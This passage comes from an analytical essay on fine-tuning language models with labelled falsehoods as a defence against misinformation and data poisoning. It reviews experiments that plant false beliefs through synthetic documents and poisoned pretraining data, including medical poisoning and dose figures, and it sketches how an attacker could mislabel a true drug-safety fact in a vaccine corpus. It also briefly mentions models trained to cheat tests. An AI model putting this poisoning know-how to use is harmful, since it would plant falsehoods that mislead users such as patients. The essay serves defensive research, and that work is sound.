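A 5% dose achieves most of the benefit, and raising the dose from 10% to 20% adds almost nothing while worsening general performance. Raza and colleagues report a 1.9-point loss on MMLU, but this is the difference between the two highest doses. The loss relative to the untuned model is 3.2 points. They warn that too high a dose could teach a model to generate misinformation, but their results show no sign of this, since rejection was highest at 20%.

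In the last experiment, the researchers used only health falsehoods for immunisation and tested the model on all three subjects.

| Subject of the test claims | Claims rejected | Difference from health |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 84.2% | |
| Science | 68.5% | −15.7 points |
| Politics | 61.8% | −22.4 points |

Raza and colleagues call this "partial but meaningful" transfer. It is the closest they come to testing remote claims, and it is in some tension with their statement that a corpus of health misinformation "will not immunize against political falsehoods". It is hard to tell how much the training helped, because they compare the rejection rates for politics and science with the rate for health, not with the untuned model's rate in each subject. The four untuned models rejected between 41.5% and 51.0% of the mixed claims. If their rate for political claims alone was similar, immunisation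 against health falsehoods raised the rejection rate for political claims by between 11 and 20 percentage points. If the untuned model already rejected political claims more often than the mixed claims, the gain was smaller.

### What fine-tuning alone might have done

The 0% row in the dose table gives results for the model before any fine-tuning. A proper control would have been the same model fine-tuned on the SQuAD questions alone, for the same number of steps. Without it, the difference between 0% and 5% combines the effect of the labelled falsehoods with the effect of the rest of the fine-tuning.

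The dose results partly make up for this. Every model from 2% upwards was fine-tuned, yet rejection still rose from 64.5% at 2% to 83.5% at 10%, which is hard to explain unless the labelled falsehoods had an effect. But other things may have changed along with the dose. With 1,611 claims, a 20% share allows only about 6,400 truthful questions, unless the researchers repeated claims. The 20% model therefore probably had either far less training on truthful questions than the 5% model or several times as many passes over each falsehood. Either difference could explain some of the loss on MMLU.

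A more interesting control would have trained the models on the corrections without the false claims. Raza and colleagues argue that "truthfulness requires negative supervision", meaning that a model must be trained on falsehoods labelled as false, but they did not test this. A model trained on the statement that vaccines contain no microchips might do as well as one also trained on the rumour that they do, without the risk of learning the rumour. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) hints that true statements alone could work. In models that researchers had deliberately poisoned, further clean training left the planted answers in place, while training on the matching true statements suppressed them.

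### Why a model might reject a claim it has not seen

If the labelled falsehoods did cause the rise from 45.8% to 76.0%, what that means for a planted claim depends on how the models came to reject claims that were not in their training data.

One possibility is that the models already had the relevant knowledge and learned to use it. Fact-checkers had debunked all 200 test claims, and the models' pretraining corpora probably contained many of the debunkings or the underlying facts. An untuned model may have learned that a rumour is false and still hedge about it because hedging is common in its training text. A few hundred examples of firm correction could change that. The gains on TruthfulQA fit this explanation well, since its questions are about familiar myths. But the explanation is discouraging for the defence against poisoning, because if an attacker has planted a claim on an obscure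 subject, the model may never have learned the correct answer.

Raza and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the models learned to recognise how misinformation sounds. A Mount Sinai health system study gives a reason to doubt that models need help with this. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers gave 20 language models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims. They presented each claim once in neutral form and ten times in the style of a named logical fallacy, such as a slippery slope or circular reasoning. Most of these styles made the models less likely to accept the claim. The models were most easily fooled by authoritative clinical prose, such as a hospital discharge note to which the researchers had added one false recommendation.

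So models already seem somewhat resistant to the rhetoric that a vaccine corpus of rumours would train them to reject. They are less resistant to the plain professional style that a competent attacker would choose for a false claim about drug safety. A vaccine corpus could, and perhaps should, include falsehoods in that style, but then their wording would not distinguish them from true claims, and the model would have to rely on facts.

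The models may also have learned a much cruder rule, which is to answer questions and reject claims. A model could do well in training this way because all the claims in the fine-tuning data were false and all the truthful items were questions. The same rule would give a perfect score on the rejection test whatever the subject, so it would produce transfer from health to politics without any understanding of misinformation. The models still accepted about a quarter of the test claims, so they had not fully adopted the rule, but even a partial tendency to reject claims would inflate the results.

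### Rejecting true claims

The rejection test contains only false claims, so a model that rejects everything scores 100%. To see whether immunisation makes a model more discerning, a researcher also has to measure how often it rejects true claims written in the same style and about the same subjects. LIAR includes statements that fact-checkers rated true, which could have been used for this.

Small increases in the rate of false alarms matter because most of the claims people ask about are true. If users ask a model about 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and it rejects 76% of the false ones, it will catch 38. If it also rejects 10% of the true claims, it will wrongly reject 95, and more than two-thirds of its rejections will be mistakes. If it instead rejects only 1% of the true claims, it will make nine or ten mistakes and be quite useful, but it would get the same 76% score in Raza and colleagues'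 test.

The stable MMLU scores are some evidence that the models did not become useless. But MMLU and TruthfulQA both consist of questions, and the SQuAD items trained the models to keep answering questions. Neither test checks whether the models accept a true statement when given one.

Raza and colleagues warn that a model immunised heavily against health misinformation "might refuse to discuss vaccines at all", and they leave measuring this trade-off to future work. They also describe the fine-tuning as training "response behavior rather than true–false classification", although in an appendix comparison they credit it with distinguishing true from false. The description in the main text seems more accurate. They liken immunisation to training a content filter on toxic language, but developers normally train such filters on harmless text too, which is how the filter learns to tell the two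 apart.

Some evidence supports this worry. Some psychologists found that an inoculation game made players suspicious of headlines in general, and Kanaan and colleagues saw something similar in language models when they put warnings in the prompt. They asked models to rate the credibility of genuine information and machine-written misleading narratives on a seven-point scale. They then calculated the probability that a model rated a random genuine item higher than a random misleading one, where 0.5 is chance, and separately measured how sceptical the model was overall.

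Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.672 without a warning. Showing it examples of the misleading narratives made it more sceptical but no better at identifying them, changing the score by less than 0.005. A message unrelated to misinformation had about the same effect. The comparison has a serious weakness, because when the researchers checked 150 of the supposedly misleading narratives, they found that 114 were true and none was verifiably false. It is therefore better evidence of how easily prompts change a model's general level of suspicion than of whether they help it detect falsehoods.

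### An experiment with a matched control

No independent group appears to have published a replication of Raza and colleagues' experiments. The fine-tuning experiment in Kanaan and colleagues' October 2026 paper comes closest, and it includes the control and the genuine examples that Raza and colleagues' experiments lack. Like the test of warnings in the same paper, it measures whether a model with simulated tools acts on false notices.

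That choice of measure matters because a high rejection rate does not guarantee that a model will keep the claims it rejects out of its decisions. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers asked five models to rate the trustworthiness of false notices and then to carry out a user's request based on them. The models took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of the cases where they had rated the notice untrustworthy.

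Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 249 machine-generated false notices and 249 genuine counterparts. In one pair, the false notice announces that a university is closing for two weeks and that students must reapply for financial aid by 5 p.m. or lose it. The genuine notice invites students to register for a volunteer fair. The model learned to decline the request in the false notice, always in the same words, and to carry out the request in the genuine one. The researchers also trained a control model for just as long on genuine notices only. They trained each model three times and tested it on 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checkers' archives and fraudulent text messages, and on 203 genuine requests.

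In half the tests, the model was first asked to rate the message's credibility. The table shows the share of attacks in which a model took the harmful action and the share of genuine requests it carried out correctly.

| Model and test | Harmful, untrained | Harmful, control | Harmful, defended | Genuine, control | Genuine, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
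| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

The control mattered because training on genuine requests alone made both models more willing to act. Harmful actions by Llama rose from 77.5% to 97.2% when the researchers asked for a rating first. The false notices cut harmful actions by 50 percentage points compared with the untrained model, and by 70 compared with the control. Without such a control, Raza and colleagues' experiment could have understated the benefit as easily as overstated it. Fine-tuning on SQuAD may have made their models more willing to go along with whatever the prompt contained.

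Protection also depended heavily on asking the model to rate the message before acting on it, even though the training examples contained no such question. Without that request, the defended Llama still acted on 70.9% of attacks, and the result varied so much across the three training runs that the defence may have had no effect. Gemma kept more of its protection without the rating. Ordinary users do not ask a chatbot to rate a message first, so the results without a rating are probably the better guide to real use.

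Gemma also carried out fewer genuine requests when the researchers asked for a rating first, completing 83.9% compared with 99.3% for its control. Without the rating question, it carried out 99.0%. The question seems to make the defended model more cautious about everything, so it takes fewer harmful actions but also completes fewer genuine requests. Adding a warning with worked examples to the prompt strengthened both effects. Gemma's harmful actions fell to 7.4%, but it completed only 71.6% of genuine requests, and the researchers advise against the combination.

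Even with these reservations, this is better evidence of generalisation than the rejection test. The training notices came from fictional organisations and the model learned only to decline, so the training gave it no facts about the real attacks. It must have learned something about what such messages look like, and without the rating question it applied this with almost no loss on genuine requests. The most obvious possibility is that it learned to recognise signs of a scam, such as urgency and demands for money or passwords. Gemini-3.6-Flash, which the researchers did not fine-tune, already behaved this way. It refused every false notice that sought payments or credentials but acted on 48% of those about schedules, locations and procedures, despite giving them very low credibility ratings.

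A planted claim about a drug has none of the signs of a scam, and the model learns it during pretraining rather than from the prompt. The experiment used only two models and the same four tools in training and testing, so it is unclear how far the protection extends, even against other false notices.

### Boosters and new falsehoods

All these experiments tested kinds of falsehood that somebody had already identified. Raza and colleagues admit that immunisation "cannot cover all possible false claims" and that new ones appear too fast for any corpus to keep up. They recommend testing models on falsehoods that emerged after the vaccine corpus was complete, but have not done so themselves.

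The proposed response to new falsehoods is a booster. This is sensible for a public rumour, because fact-checkers will usually notice it and write a correction that the developer can use. A planted claim need not spread among people, so the first sign of it may be a wrong answer from a finished model. The developer could prepare a booster only after somebody had recognised that answer as wrong, and by then the claim would be on the list of known falsehoods.

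### Training a model to produce falsehoods on request

Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko, psychologists at the University of Cambridge, propose another form of immunisation in *Large language models need immunisation to protect against misinformation* (2026), a commentary on the Mount Sinai study published with it in *The Lancet Digital Health*. HealthExec reports that they recommend "inoculation prompting", in which the developer fine-tunes the model on false health claims while instructing it to produce misinformation. This standing instruction, called a system prompt, comes before the user's message. In normal use, the developer replaces it with an instruction to be helpful.

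This reverses Raza and colleagues' method, because the model would learn to produce the false claim itself, but only when the label in effect instructs it to. The hope is that the model will associate such claims with requests for misinformation, and so be more likely to answer truthfully or challenge false claims when there is no such request.

The commentary does not test this prediction on false health claims. The prediction also applies less directly to poisoning than the word "immunisation" suggests. Fine-tuning would teach the model to associate the falsehoods in the developer's dataset with the misinformation prompt. A planted claim missing from the dataset would stay associated with ordinary questions, unless the model already treated it as similar to those falsehoods. The model might well not do so if it had learned the claim from what looked like a package leaflet.

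## Can a model learn the falsehood and ignore the label?

Immunisation depends on a model learning the label "false" along with the claim, but a model can learn the claim without the label. In one set of experiments, models trained on thousands of false documents that each opened with a warning, and they still came to treat the claims as true unless the claims were absurd. Those models trained on whole documents, while immunisation trains a model to reply to a claim, which is an important difference.

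### What the training objective rewards

In next-token training, the developer adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, it is

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)],

where each p is the probability that the model assigned to a token after reading the ones before it. Every token counts. If a document reads "The following is false: this drug is safe in pregnancy", the words of the claim contribute to the loss just as the warning does, and training makes them more probable.

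Because the warning comes first, the model could learn to make the claim more probable only after a warning, which is what the developer wants. But making the claim more probable everywhere also reduces the loss on this document, and that loss doesn't measure how the model will later answer a patient's question. The model has to learn from other training text not to repeat the claim when there is no warning, and such text may be plentiful for a famous myth but scarce for an obscure drug.

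Fine-tuning on conversations can avoid most of this problem. Developers normally compute the loss only on the assistant's reply, so when a user states a false claim and the assistant rejects it, the model isn't trained to produce the user's statement. Raza and colleagues use this format for immunisation, training the model's responses on pairs of claims and corrections. But corrections tend to repeat what they correct. One reply in their paper calls the hollow-Earth idea "a disproven myth", which still trains the model to write about a hollow Earth, although in a sentence that denies it.

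There is some evidence that leaving the user's words out of the loss weakens a model's belief in a falsehood. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, generated conversations in which the assistant asserted a falsehood. Models absorbed it about as well as from documents when the loss was computed on both sides of the conversation, but believed it less when the loss was computed only on the replies. These replies endorsed the falsehood, however, so the comparison doesn't show how training on replies that reject it would affect a model.

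### How synthetic documents implant a fact

Slocum and colleagues wanted to give models false beliefs, which is useful for some safety tests. Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, resembles a poisoning attack by someone with full control of the fine-tuning data. The researchers write a description of a world in which the false fact is true, including its background and consequences. A language model then lists types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and writes and revises documents of those types. The researchers fine-tune the target model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

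They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a large open model from Meta. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Others were invented versions of recent events, or subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane. The "egregious" ones, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

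Belief typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to create a backdoor, at most an eighth as many, which is consistent with the suspicion that planting a claim takes more text than planting a trigger. The comparison is loose because Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model on data that were half poison, while Souly and colleagues scattered their poisoned documents through a pretraining corpus.

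Replacing well-known institutions in the documents with fictional ones, or removing every sign of credibility, made little difference. It mattered much more that the documents agreed with each other and stated the false fact directly, and an attacker can easily write documents that do both.

### How to measure depth of belief

A model can repeat a sentence without using it for anything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore used three measures of "belief depth", the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining.

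Generality is whether the model applies the fact in tasks that don't mention it. The researchers implanted the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), then asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Robustness is whether the belief survives a challenge. They told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, and they had another model argue against the belief for four turns. They also used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true.

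Except for the egregious facts, the implanted beliefs did well on most of these tests. The models used them in indirectly related tasks, and some tried to persuade the opposing model of the falsehood. More reasoning hardly helped. Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, switched positions partway through in at most 10% of cases. In a stricter test on a smaller model, probes trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths could not identify the most plausible falsehoods.

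Models learned the egregious falsehoods less robustly. A model would use the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, then correctly call the law false when asked to find the error in a text.

"Belief" may be too strong a word for this. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that implanting a fact doesn't make it easier to tell what a model believes, since the model may be playing a role or may treat the fact differently in another context. Slocum and colleagues tested for simple pretence by asking an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true. Its answers looked convincing until they told it to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the fine-tuned models mostly kept asserting their false facts under the same instruction. This makes simple pretence unlikely, although a more persistent role would be hard to rule out.

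The distinction hardly matters to a patient who asks about a drug, but it matters more for judging immunisation, because a correction can also be shallow. Slocum and colleagues found that training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions about the fact, but much worse for questions about its consequences. A vaccine corpus that pairs each claim with one short correction is closer to the paraphrases than to the varied documents. An immunised model might reject the claim about the drug when a user states it but still rely on it when drafting a treatment plan, and Raza and colleagues' rejection test would not detect this.

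### Documents with warnings

Slocum and colleagues also tested the effect of labelling the training text as false. They began every document with a sentence saying that it was synthetic and had been inserted to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of the false story and pointed out which parts were wrong. They also tried more conspicuous wording, including "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan".

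| Mark in the training data | Plausible false facts | Egregious false facts |
|---|---|---|
| Warning at the top of documents | Little or no effect | Weaker belief |
| Warning that also lists the errors | Little or no effect | Weaker belief |
| Warning inside conversations | No effect | Weaker belief |
| Instruction to pretend, in documents | Belief reduced, not eliminated | No belief |
| Instruction to pretend, in conversations | No belief | No belief |

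The models could understand the warnings. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models pointed to the disclaimer and said no. Even without a disclaimer, the original Llama rated most of the documents as obviously machine-written, yet it still learned from them. Either the models did not use this ability to recognize suspect documents during training, or they used it and learned the content anyway.

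Teaching a model about synthetic document fine-tuning in general did not protect it either. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the method before implanting the false facts, and its belief in them was just as strong as without that training.

The standard recipe put a meaningless tag before each synthetic document and excluded the tag from the loss. This made the model less likely to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations, but barely weakened its belief in that fact. A developer who only measured how often the model brought up the falsehood could wrongly conclude that the label had worked.

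These results are a serious objection to putting labelled falsehoods into a pretraining corpus as documents, but weaker evidence against immunisation as Raza and colleagues practise it. Slocum and colleagues' documents each asserted the falsehood for about 500 tokens after the warning, whereas a correction denies it. A fact-checking article falls in between, because it repeats the claim but mostly explains why it is wrong. Slocum and colleagues did not test such articles.

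Different wording might make a label more effective. In informal fine-tuning experiments described in an online forum post, stating plainly that the document was false had little effect. Attributing the text to a known fiction writer, or having a credible expert dispute it, reduced belief considerably more. This may be because novels and expert rebuttals are common in pretraining text, while documents labelled as false are rare.

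This evidence is very weak. The experiments used a single claim, so they could not show whether the model had learned to heed the label or only to disbelieve that claim. When a reader raised this objection, the experimenter agreed that differences in phrasing explained much of the result and said it was hard to make general-purpose denials work. Testing the idea on many claims would take few resources, and a developer should do so before relying on it.

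### Telling the model to pretend

Telling the model to pretend worked far better than any warning. Before each training conversation, Slocum and colleagues told the model in a message that a set of claims was false but that it had to act as though they were true. The assistant then asserted the claims in the conversation. When the researchers removed the message for testing, the model no longer asserted them.

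They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. A simpler explanation is that if the instruction already makes the false reply probable, the model can achieve a low loss on that reply without changing what it says elsewhere. A warning alone doesn't make the false text probable, because marking a document as false does little to help the model predict 500 tokens of confident assertion.

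Work on other unwanted behaviour supports this explanation. Anthropic reports that models trained on code that cheats its tests learned less cheating when the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating, while irrelevant changes to the prompts had much less effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that requesting an undesirable trait during training made the trait much rarer once they removed the request. Van der Linden and Kyrychenko want to apply this technique to health misinformation, and the result on pretending is the closest available test of their proposal.

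It shows that a developer can keep a model from absorbing the falsehoods in a dataset. The experiment did not test whether the model also learned to reject falsehoods it met elsewhere, which is a harder goal. Inoculation prompting is also dangerous if a processing error drops the instruction that serves as the label. Because the replies assert the false claim, the remaining conversations would be of the kind that Slocum and colleagues used to implant false beliefs. Raza and colleagues' replies reject the claim, so they still point towards the truth if someone deletes the word "false" from the record.

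### Believing whatever the prompt states

In Slocum and colleagues' main experiments, each fine-tuning run implanted one fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on synthetic documents about many false facts, and put the relevant fact in the tags before each document. They then put new false facts in the tags and asked the model questions about them.

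The habit generalised to new facts. On simple questions, the original model went along with 9% of them, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The researchers also had a simulated user push back twice, first saying that reliable sources disagreed and then demanding a correction. The original model still asserted the false fact at the end of 0.6% of these conversations. The fine-tuned model did so in 47%, and in 55% after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for using the fact without mentioning the tags.

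The false fact stayed in the prompt throughout, so this does not directly measure how hard it is to argue a model out of something it learned in pretraining. The reinforcement learning also rewarded the behaviour that the main tests measure, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that it may have taught the model to hide its source without making it believe the false fact more deeply. They therefore also examined the model's internal activity with a "Jacobian lens", which translates that activity into the words it points towards. Words such as "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared when the original model read a false fact in the tags, but almost never when the fine-tuned model did.

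A mark can control when a model acts on a claim, which is encouraging for a vaccine corpus. But when Sutradhar and Roger trained on tagged documents alone, the false claims also appeared in answers without tags. They had to add ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, all answered as the original model would answer them. They also chose the lowest of three learning rates (the size of each adjustment in training), because at the higher two the model acted on the false claims even with no tag present. A developer who wants the word "false" to control what a model learns probably needs similar contrasting examples, and needs to test the model with the label absent.

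If the labels failed completely, the damage might extend beyond the listed claims, because a model that trains on many unmarked falsehoods could learn to accept false statements in general. Fine-tuning weakened the internal signs of falsity even for false statements outside the tags, though these signs remained stronger outside the tags than inside them.

The training also made models more likely to rate invented things as real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 invented things, such as the mineral "orrenite" and the "Ondari River", were real or fictional. The original model put the average probability that they were real at 0.8%. Models trained on documents about just one false fact put it at 34.3%, and the model with tags put it at 11.6%. Confidence in real things did not fall. These models had trained on thousands of documents asserting falsehoods, many more than a vaccine corpus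 would contain, so the figures are better evidence of what kind of damage is possible than of how large it would be.

### Training a model against what it believes

A wrong label causes a different problem. Suppose the vaccine corpus labels as false a statement that the model correctly represents as true. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to deny the statement, even though the model still represents it as true.

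Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of conflict in *Knowingly Wrong* by fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The answers were sorted into five levels of wrongness, and none was harmful in itself. The researchers then asked unrelated open-ended questions and counted "misaligned" answers, which an automated judge considered harmful or contrary to human interests. Among models trained on wrong mathematics answers, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 4% with the mildest errors to more than 60% with the worst. The models gave wrong answers when questions were open-ended, but on multiple-choice questions they still assigned more probability to the right answers.

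In a second experiment, the researchers changed one fact at a time. For each of 12 well-known facts, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, they generated two sets of false answers. For one set, they instructed a model to answer incorrectly and never admit it. For the other, they described a coherent world in which the false version was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the target model saw only questions and answers.

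Both sets taught the model to state the falsehood. According to a truthfulness probe, the instructed answers left more of the original belief intact. They also generally caused more misalignment. Among models trained on the instructed answers, the correlation between remaining belief in the truth and misalignment was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. These correlations come from 12 facts, including one outlier (a claim about Pluto), so they are good evidence of a relationship but too imprecise to predict the effect of a particular dataset. The two sets also differed in wording, which may explain some of the difference in their effects.

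A few wrong labels in a vaccine corpus would probably not have such dramatic effects. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on false answers, whereas a vaccine corpus is a small part of the fine-tuning data and most of its labels should be right. The most worrying errors for this side effect are well-known truths marked false. If the model hasn't learned a firm answer on a subject, it will more likely just learn the mistake.

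The finding complicates correcting models that are already poisoned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a model can't distinguish a true update from a false one when both contradict what it has learned. If an attacker has trained a model to treat a drug as safe in pregnancy, an accurate correction contradicts the model's learned information just as a falsehood would. Training it to repeat a bare denial could leave the planted belief in place and create the same conflict. The better results with a coherent story suggest that corrections should explain the evidence and its consequences, so that the model has a consistent account to learn. Nobody has tested this on a planted claim, and a developer who tries it should check for misalignment as well as correct answers.

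### The vaccine corpus as a target

An attacker could exploit the label by getting a true statement into the vaccine corpus marked as false. To hide a drug's dangers, for example, they might insert "this drug can harm an unborn child" with a false label and a reassuring "correction". If the model heeds the label, the immunisation procedure would then train it to give the attacker's answer.

The vaccine corpus is harder for an attacker to reach than a pretraining corpus, but it is much smaller. Raza and colleagues' main experiment used 1,611 false claims, so 100 malicious items on one subject would make up about 6% of the set. The developer also trains on it late, which leaves less training afterwards to counteract an error. No published experiment seems to have tampered with the labels, so it's unclear how many items it would take to reverse a model's answer about one drug.

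Once somebody notices a bad answer, the records that Raza and colleagues want developers to keep would help to find its cause. They also want an oversight body to review the selection of claims. Neither safeguard is sure to catch a fact-checker's mistake or an attacker's change to a database that developers trust.

Publishing the dataset makes mislabelled items easier to spot, but it also makes the claims harder to quarantine. A crawler can collect a public dataset, and another developer may then pretrain a model on the claims as ordinary text. The experiments with warnings suggest that the labels would do little to stop that model from believing plausible claims. However, those experiments used thousands of documents to implant beliefs, while the dataset would contain a single copy of each claim, so the risk from publishing it is probably small unless many sites copy it.

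Honest mistakes may be more common than sabotage. Machine-generated falsehoods are a particular risk. Kanaan and colleagues found that most of the supposedly misleading narratives they checked were true. Labels can also go out of date. Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Slocum and colleagues used in one of their false facts, won American approval and later left the market. A fact-check that rejected rumours of its withdrawal could have been right when published but wrong by the time a developer trained on it.

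Contested claims are harder, because further checking may not settle them. Raza and colleagues admit that "edge cases abound" even if developers keep to claims that scientists broadly agree are false. Their own corpus includes political statements, which scientific consensus often doesn't settle. Following the rule strictly would shift the corpus towards famous myths, which models are most likely to treat as false already.

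Automated screening would catch some of these errors. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried filters for harmful content, which flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset. A method that used the untuned model's internal activity on the data was more sensitive to falsehood, and gave false answers higher scores on traits such as dishonesty than it gave matched true answers. A developer could use something similar to find labels that conflict with what the model has already learned. In a poisoned model, though, the check might pass the planted claim and flag its correction, so a person with independent evidence would have to settle the disagreement.

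## Can later correction remove a planted claim?

Every commercial model goes through a lot of further training, which may weaken a planted claim even if the developer doesn't know about it. A developer who knows what the attacker planted can also train the model on the truth. Researchers have tested both kinds of training on models they poisoned themselves.

These experiments come closest to testing immunisation against poisoning, although none of them used labelled falsehoods. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't mention the planted claim, so it gives a baseline for neighbouring and remote claims. For those claims, immunisation is only useful if it removes more of the poison than the developer's usual training would. Training on the truth about a known planted claim is similar to immunising against a listed claim.

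### What ordinary fine-tuning leaves behind

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. In their belief manipulation attack, they planted answers to 100 comparisons. Half compared rival products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other half were factual, and the planted answers were all false, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. They had a language model write 50 questions about each comparison. They put 40 of these into the poison, as short conversations ending in the planted answer, and kept 10 for testing.

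The researchers then fine-tuned the models on general conversations and safe replies to harmful requests, and afterwards applied preference training on the same datasets. Neither step was meant to correct the planted answers. They then checked whether each model gave more probability to a reply with the planted answer or to one with the opposite answer. Poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. The 7-billion-parameter model, for example, replied that Texas is smaller than California and made up an area for each.

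Zhang and colleagues call an effect "persistent" if the poisoned model differs measurably from an unpoisoned one, so this result is weaker than the word suggests. They planted beliefs only at the 0.1% rate and tested lower rates only with a gibberish backdoor. Divided evenly, 0.1% is about a million tokens per comparison, roughly the amount at which models began to believe Slocum and colleagues' false facts. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the data through Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of their source corpus. That would be harder in a newer corpus such as Dolma 3, where Wikipedia's share is far smaller.

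Graf and colleagues adapted the experiment to test whether poisoned web comments would affect a model. They used three of the product comparisons (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna) and planted one in each model. Their models were smaller, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations and safety examples, none of them poisoned, and did no preference training.

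The table shows how far the poison moved a model's preference towards the planted brand, in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size. In these runs the poison was a conversation between a "User" and an "Assistant".

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before → after fine-tuning | 0.01% poison, before → after | 0.1% poison, before → after | Share left at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 | 40% |
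| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 | 14% |

At the highest dose, fine-tuning left 40% of the effect in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. At the lower doses, the two largest models kept slightly more, up to about a fifth. The remaining effects in these two models are only one to three points, measured on 20 test questions for each of three brand pairs, so some of them may be noise. When the poison had no conversation markers, as in an ordinary comment, almost no effect remained at 709 million parameters (+0.1 points) or 1.3 billion (−0.3).

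At the lowest dose, the effect before fine-tuning grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, though the poisoned share of the training text was the same. The larger models trained on more text and therefore on more poison, so an attacker's ability to plant a preference seems to depend on the amount of poisoned text as well as its share.

### Why the two experiments differ

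Graf and colleagues got more reassuring results than Zhang and colleagues, even though they used more poison per comparison. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, their 0.1% dose was about 52 million tokens on a single pair of brands, some 50 times what Zhang and colleagues used for each comparison. Even their 0.01% dose was about five times as much.

The format of the poison may matter more. Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison in the formats of five chat models, which could have taught their models to give the planted answer in any conversation. Graf and colleagues used one format per model. They tested each pretrained model in its poison's format but the fine-tuned models in a new chat format. Part of the drop after fine-tuning could therefore come from the change of format, in which case the planted preference might reappear if a prompt resembled the poison. Graf and colleagues could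 check this by testing the fine-tuned models in the poison's format. The two teams also used different fine-tuning data, and only Zhang and colleagues planted factual errors.

These results are hard to extend to larger models. If the trend that Graf and colleagues found continued, almost no effect would remain at 7 billion parameters, but Zhang and colleagues measured effects in models up to that size and saw no clear relationship with size. Commercial models are larger and train for much longer. Ordinary fine-tuning probably weakens most planted preferences, by an amount that depends on the training recipe, but nobody has measured how much would remain in a commercial model. Anyone who tests immunisation on a poisoned model will therefore need a second poisoned model, given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, for comparison.

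### The medical attack

The New York University attack on medical answers, which Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, gives more reason for pessimism. According to TechSpot, the researchers started with the Pile, a widely used training corpus, and chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields with convincing medical misinformation written by GPT-3.5. The trained models gave more harmful answers about the targeted topics and about medical topics that the researchers had not targeted.

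They then reduced the poisoned text to 0.001% of the training data. According to TechSpot, more than 7% of answers still contained incorrect information, but that number means little without the rate for a clean model. A review article, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, puts the increase in harmful completions at 4.8%. The poison caused most of the errors if that means percentage points, but very few if it is a relative increase. NYU Langone, the university's hospital system, describes the added risk as significant and reports that standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models.

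TechSpot also reports that instruction tuning and changes to the prompt failed to repair the models. That is some evidence against relying on ordinary fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether tuning can correct a listed claim, because TechSpot doesn't report whether the tuning data addressed the planted falsehoods. The spread to untargeted topics is a bigger problem for immunisation, because a developer who corrected every claim in every planted document might still have a model that gives worse medical advice in general. The researchers' remedy was to screen the model's answers against a database of medical facts, which doesn't change the model itself.

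### Planting a claim by repetition

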